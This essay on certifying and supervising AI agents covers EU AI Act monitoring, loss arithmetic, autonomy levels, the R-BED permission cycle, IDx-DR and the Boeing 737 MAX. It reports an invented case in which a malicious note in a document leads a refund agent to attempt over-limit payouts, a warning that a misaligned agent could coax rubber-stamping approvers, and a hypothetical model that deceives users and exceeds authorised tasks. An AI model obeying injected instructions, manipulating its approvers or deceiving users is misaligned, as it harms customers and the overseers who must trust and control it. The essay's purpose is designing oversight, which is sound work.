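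The EU AI Act also requires monitoring for high-risk systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, but not for the refund agent. Under Article 72, the provider must have a documented system for collecting and analysing data on the tool's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. Under Article 26, a shop that uses the tool must also monitor it and tell the provider about risks it discovers. These duties will apply from December 2027.

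The Act doesn't set a sample size or an alarm threshold for this monitoring. One provider could review 100 decisions a day and another 100 a year, and the second would learn about a new fault much later. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the Act's reporting system still lags behind those for aircraft and medicines in coverage and enforcement. The United States has no general requirement for companies to monitor AI systems against the conditions under which they were approved.

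### Why monitoring needs a baseline

In 2026, Australia's financial regulator, APRA, criticised banks, insurers and pension funds for relying on point-in-time assessments of AI systems that change. Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, agrees with the criticism but argues that monitoring can't replace such assessments. A monitor is software, and somebody chose its measurements and thresholds. If a second AI system does the monitoring, somebody has to check that system too. Brown concludes that a qualified, independent person must examine the monitoring itself at a point in time, using evidence that already exists.

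As support, Brown cites a technical specification for continuous auditing that the European standards body ETSI published in January 2026. The specification requires stakeholders to review and approve the plan for what to measure and how before the automatic checks begin. They must repeat this review after any significant change to the system, its data or the requirements.

Brown founded and runs BABL AI, a company that sells independent audits, and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the need for a baseline doesn't depend on Brown's opinion. The monitor in the worked example can't show whether 1 per cent was a sensible failure rate to accept, whether the sample is random, or whether the reviewers recognise a wrong refund. Methods that look only for change would also miss a model that had been equally bad since the first day.

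The argument is weaker on who should do the review. ETSI's specification allows a provider to act as its own auditor, so it requires an initial review but not always an independent one. The case for an outside reviewer is that companies have a conflict of interest when they judge their own work. An outsider's review could be fairly small. For the refund agent, an assessor could relabel 200 past cases, check how the software draws its sample, and insert some known errors to see whether they trigger the alarm. Brown says such a review can take weeks and happen much less often than the monitoring it supports.

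## When an AI system may act without supervision

The retailer now has 300 clean tests, an auditor's report, a certificate and a working monitor for version 4.2 of the refund agent. The certificate justifies letting the agent pay refunds with nobody watching only if five other things are true.

| Premise | How it could be false for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The agent in use is the version that the assessor examined | The laboratory has replaced the model since the test |
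| The agent does the job that the assessor tested | The retailer has started to let it change delivery addresses |
| The retailer can bear the harm from each failure | A wrong refund costs £50, but nobody can recall leaked card details |
| Somebody will notice the failures | Shoppers who receive too much money rarely complain |
| Somebody can stop the agent in time | The only employee who can suspend payments doesn't work at weekends |

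The retailer can check the first two premises against the scope in the assessor's report. The other three depend on the retailer's business as much as on the agent, so testing the agent alone cannot establish them.

### What each failure costs

The 300 clean tests put an upper bound of 1 per cent on the agent's failure rate. To turn that into money, the retailer multiplies:

highest expected daily loss = tasks per day × upper bound on the failure rate × loss per failure

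If a system handles 1,000 tasks a day, fails at 1% of them and loses £50 per failure, the expected loss is £500 a day. A large retailer might accept that, especially if its human staff used to make mistakes that cost £400 a day.

Suppose a wholesaler wants the same agent to pay suppliers' invoices. An assessor runs 300 tests of that job too, without a failure, and issues the same certificate with the same 1 per cent bound. Here a failure means sending £50,000 to a fraudster who empties the account within the hour. The highest expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × £50,000, or £500,000 a day. The evidence is as strong as it was for the first job, but here it does not support letting the agent act alone.

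The wholesaler can work backwards to find out how much testing it would need. To keep the expected loss to £500 a day, the failure rate must be no higher than 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 clean tests by the rule of three. In general:

clean tests needed = 3 × tasks per day × loss per failure ÷ tolerable daily loss

The speed of detection matters in the same way. The monitor that reviewed 20 cases a day let through about 340 extra failures before it detected a rise in the failure rate to 5 per cent. Those failures would cost the retailer £17,000 and the wholesaler £17 million.

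### Limiting what a failure can do

Limiting the harm from a failure is often easier than proving that failures are rare. If the payment software blocks payouts above a total of £2,000 a day unless a person approves them, the retailer can't lose more than that each day in unapproved refunds, even if the agent is wrong every time. This is true whatever the failure rate, provided that the limit works and the agent can't change it.

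Permissions can also depend on whether somebody can undo the action. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding when to deploy AI systems, sorts an agent's actions into four classes of reversibility. The examples and permissions below apply these classes to the refund agent.

| Class | Example | A reasonable permission |
|---|---|---|
| No outside effect | Reading the refund policy | Act alone |
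| Automatically reversible | Scheduling a refund that software can cancel for 24 hours | Act alone, with a person or a program checking the queue |
| Reversible with effort or compensation | Paying a refund at once | Act alone up to a limit |
| Irreversible | Sending a shopper's card details outside the company | Never, or only after a person approves it |

The same action can move from one class to another. A refund that leaves the account immediately is hard to recover, but holding it for a day makes it easy to cancel. But the hold also makes honest shoppers wait a day longer for their money.

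Releasing the agent in stages limits the harm while the retailer gathers evidence. At first, the agent could propose refunds for staff to decide. It could then decide 5 per cent of requests, or 50 a day, while staff review every decision afterwards. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, failures at this stage would cost about £25 a day. After 30 days without a failure, the retailer would have evidence from 1,500 real requests, and the upper bound on the failure rate would fall to 0.2 per cent.

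Those cases may still be easier than later ones. Fraudsters have little reason to study an agent that handles one request in twenty, but more reason once it handles them all. The retailer should therefore keep the payment limits when it moves to the next stage.

### Autonomy levels and certificates

Permission to act alone can come in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) recommends grading autonomy because a program that follows a fixed sequence of steps needs less oversight than an agent that acts independently. Rules that treat them alike will require too much oversight of the program or too little of the agent.

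Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | What it would mean for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee handles the request and asks the agent to look things up |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent share the work, and the employee can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks the employee for advice and preferences |
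| 4 | Approver | The agent decides, and the employee approves consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays, and the employee can only read the logs or switch it off |

The shop's agent works at about level 4 for refunds above £200 and level 5 for smaller ones. Feng and colleagues stress that developers choose the level, so a very capable agent can still operate at level 2.

They also propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The third party would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, although renewal might be quick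 after a minor change. Such certificates would directly address the premises about version and use.

An autonomy certificate would not establish that the stated level is safe, so the retailer would still need the loss calculation. Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by first testing it with no help, then adding more human involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. If that rate is 97 per cent, and the refund agent reaches it without help, the agent counts as level 5 but could still make 30 wrong decisions a day.

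The level can also overstate how much control the user has. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will become "rubber stamps", and that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions. If an employee approves everything, a level 4 agent is about as dangerous as one at level 5. Feng and colleagues propose the certificates but report no trial of them.

### R-BED's cycle of permission

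R-BED, short for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, goes further by connecting each permission to the evidence behind it. Srivastava, an independent researcher, published it in November 2026. It has a cycle of five steps:

1. **Evaluation.** The company states its claims about the system, sets a pass mark for each one before testing, and records the results.
2. **Authorisation.** A named person permits a specific use until a specific date. Once the date passes, the permission no longer exists.
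3. **Monitoring.** Staff watch for signs of the harms that matter most, with more frequent checks where the possible harm is greater.
4. **Challenge.** Somebody independent tries to defeat the safeguards and the monitor itself.
5. **Reassessment.** The company renews the permission, restricts it, refers the decision to a higher authority, repairs the system or stops it.

Srivastava illustrates the cycle with an invented refund agent. In 3 of 20 tests, a malicious note in a document leads the agent to attempt a refund above its limit. In another test, the evaluators force 25 attempts at such refunds, and none goes through. The true rate at which they would go through could still be as high as 13.7 per cent, which is above the 10 per cent pass mark. R-BED therefore classes the claim that the limit holds as "unresolved", which counts as a reason to withhold full permission.

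The company then adds a check on the payment server, outside the model's control. An independent team forces 60 attempts and again none goes through, which lowers the bound to 6 per cent. The agent still attempts the forbidden refunds, but the server blocks them. Under R-BED, the company may now run a pilot on 5 per cent of requests for 30 days, with human approval still required. The 5 per cent cap limits how many people a failure can affect but doesn't prevent one, so the pilot also depends on the server's check.

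Full release remains blocked because the claim that no unauthorised refund is ever completed is absolute, and the company has no evidence from realistic use to support it. A pilot in which no unauthorised refund was completed would help, but it could not prove the claim however long it ran, so somebody must still decide how much evidence is enough.

Srivastava also requires companies to credit a safeguard only with the reduction in harm that the evidence supports. In a made-up example, failures cause harm in 12 of 40 tests without a safeguard and in 1 of 80 with it. On the raw figures, the safeguard appears to prevent 96 per cent of the harm. After allowing for chance in both samples, the cautious estimate is 59 per cent.

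When something changes, R-BED withdraws only the evidence that depends on it. A major change to the model would invalidate the test of the refund limit, while a small correction to the instructions might invalidate nothing. This takes much less work than repeating every test. But Srivastava acknowledges that the method doesn't yet account for many small changes adding up, so a vendor could rewrite the agent's instructions over twenty minor updates without triggering a retest.

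Parts of R-BED, such as the statistical bounds and layered safeguards, are established practice elsewhere, but the combination has no track record. Srivastava invented the agent and every test result, and provides a script that checks the arithmetic. Nobody has tested whether the combination leads to better decisions, or whether companies could afford to keep the records. The paper lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including that independent challengers find failures that a company's own staff miss.

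### Machines that already act alone

Certified machines such as passenger lifts run without an attendant. British rules require a thorough examination of workplace passenger lifts every six months. If a lift car descends too fast, a mechanical device triggers brakes that grip the guide rails, whatever the control software does.

A closer comparison is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of 900 patients at ten ordinary clinics, with the software finalised beforehand. Clinic staff with four hours' training took the photographs, and a specialist reading centre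 judged each patient independently.

Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease. IDx-DR detected 173 and missed 25, or about one in eight. It also wrongly referred 65 of the other 621 patients. The adjusted detection rate was 87.2 per cent, just above the target of 85 per cent. An almost identical system reached 97 per cent in a laboratory study. Part of the drop came from the stricter reference standard and part from the less experienced photographers, which is a good reason to test a system where people will use it. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with the company that makes IDx-DR.

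IDx-DR misses one patient in eight, far more than the refund agent's limit of 1 per cent would allow. The FDA's decision to let it work alone still makes sense because of what happens after an error and what would happen without the system. IDx-DR refers patients to a specialist and doesn't treat them, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit. It detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, and those it clears should be screened again later. Fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye examinations on schedule, so for many the alternative is no examination. In earlier studies, eye specialists who examined patients directly found between 33 and 73 per cent of cases, measured against the same reference standard as IDx-DR, though those were different patients.

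The FDA's decision, republished by Innolitics, also limits the permission to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and to one named camera model. If the system can't produce a result, the clinic must retest the patient or refer them to a specialist. The federal rules for this type of software, in eCFR's *Title 21*, require tests under expected conditions of use, operator training, and a protocol that identifies which technical changes could affect safety.

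The maker has had to submit new evidence as the product changed. Innolitics' *K203629* records that it submitted a version with a new user interface to the FDA in 2021, along with a usability study. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study, at eight clinics, of a version with a cheaper handheld camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, by Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), reports three trials of a competing product, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients.

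IDx-DR takes photographs as input and gives one of a few fixed outputs, while the refund agent reads anything a shopper types and can use several tools. Fraudsters also try to fool the agent, a problem IDx-DR doesn't have with patients. The agent's underlying model can change overnight without a trial.

The maker of IDx-DR is also accountable for the system's mistakes. American makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the maker of IDx-DR also accepts liability by contract, an arrangement the paper calls exceptional. Papakonstantinou and colleagues find that the United States has no standard, compulsory way to report failures of most AI systems.

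When no clinician reads the images, nobody routinely corrects the AI system's errors. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) describes this loss of continual feedback as a tradeoff for reaching more patients. A clinic could recover some of that feedback by sending a specialist a random sample of the patients the system has cleared.

### Changes approved in advance

Requiring a new authorisation for every change would discourage companies from fixing their products. The FDA can therefore approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

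The company can then make those changes without applying again if it follows the plan. Releasing an updated version that misses its performance target is a deviation from the plan. In the 2024 version of its guidance, FDA warns that deviations would generally make the product illegal to sell, and that the agency could seize it or seek a court order.

One company used such a plan to update Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) reports that the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original. The developers could not test it on patients whose data had been used in training, and they had to check that the update was no worse for particular groups of patients.

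A similar plan could work for the refund agent. The vendor might list monthly updates to the policy documents, and release each one only if the agent passes 3,000 fixed cases and does no worse than before on gift vouchers or discounted orders. Replacing the model would be harder to plan for, because the vendor can't describe a model that the laboratory hasn't built yet.

Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, make the same criticism of a European proposal to adopt these plans for medical devices. They welcome the idea but point out that it covers only changes a company can foresee, so it does not suit systems that keep learning or agents that consult databases whose contents change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) likewise warns that an approved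 plan does not give blanket permission for new uses or allow unrestricted replacement of the model.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), one of the world's most experienced safety regulators, certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane's MCAS software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

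Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS misfire and respond correctly. The crews of both planes did not respond as assumed, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The pilots faced several alarms at once. Aerospace America explains that these added to their workload and did not prompt them to carry out the right procedure immediately. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to the full combination of alarms.

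The NTSB also found that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how several alarms might affect a crew. The certificate therefore depended on a claim about human behaviour that nobody had properly tested. Boeing and the FAA both concluded that the certification had complied with the rules, which the chairman of the congressional inquiry called "mind-boggling", according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. The inquiry also blamed Boeing's lack of openness and weak FAA oversight, so better assumptions about pilots might not have been enough.

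Pilots were supposed to act as a safeguard on the Boeing 737 MAX, and that safeguard failed in the first crash. Regulators then relied on it again by reminding pilots of the correct procedure and letting the plane keep flying. They grounded it worldwide only after the second crash, 132 days later.

Before certifying a refund agent, an assessor may check that large refunds go to an employee for approval but assume that the employee reads each request. During a sale, that employee might have 15 seconds for each request and three other warnings on the screen. To test the assumption, the assessor would have to watch staff on a busy day.

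### Can people supervise the system?

Critics of human supervision say it is expensive and works badly. Suppose an employee earning £15 an hour needs three minutes to check each refund. Checking all 1,000 daily requests takes 50 hours and costs £750, to prevent losses of at most £500, or £350 if the employee catches 70 per cent of the mistakes. For small refunds, the retailer would do better to let the agent act alone within firm limits.

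There is also good evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even for the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Refunds are easier to judge than scans, but refund staff have less training and much less time.

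This evidence counts more against supervision that exists in name only than against supervision in general. Srivastava would credit a company for human review only after someone has planted known errors in the reviewers' queue, at a realistic workload, and counted how many they catch. If they catch 30 out of 40, their detection rate could plausibly be as low as 59 per cent, and the company should use that figure. The company gets no credit for a reviewer who can't block or reverse the action.

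The retailer can also make the job easier. Staff can decide on the right outcome before they see the agent's proposal, as the monitor's reviewers do. Sending them only 20 unusual requests a day, instead of 1,000 mostly routine ones, gives them time to read each one. This requires software that picks out the unusual requests reliably without depending on the agent's confidence, which may be highest when the agent is wrong.

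When the stakes are high, supervision is worth its cost but may not be enough. For the wholesaler, £750 of checking could prevent £350,000 of expected losses a day, but up to £150,000 would remain. It needs another safeguard, such as software that pays only into bank accounts that staff have already verified by phone.

It isn't safe to assume that two barriers fail independently, because an invoice convincing enough to fool one may also fool the other. If reviewers miss 20 per cent of bad payments and the software misses 10 per cent, multiplying the two rates gives 2 per cent missed by both. The true figure could be anywhere from 0, if they miss different payments, to 10 per cent, if the reviewers miss every bad payment that the software misses.

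### Refusing and withdrawing permission

Evidence about an AI system is useful for deciding whether it may act without supervision only if the evidence can lead to a refusal. Suppose the laboratory that supplies the agent's model is about to release a new version, but its own tests show that the new model deceives users more often and has more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The laboratory shelves that model and later releases a different one that meets its standards.

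If a laboratory shelved a model because it failed the tests, the tests would have worked as intended, even though the delay cost the laboratory money. But if the laboratory set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, outsiders couldn't tell how far short the model fell or whether its successor passed comfortably.

Withdrawing permission from a system in use is harder, because people have come to depend on it. The retailer should decide in advance which events will lead it to suspend the agent, who can suspend it at any hour, and who will do its work in the meantime. Staff would need about 50 hours to handle each day's 1,000 requests. If the retailer has dismissed its refund staff, the manager who can suspend the agent may hesitate to do so, and the agent will keep paying refunds while everyone looks for another solution. Having staff handle all the refunds one day each quarter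 would show whether the retailer can still do without the agent.
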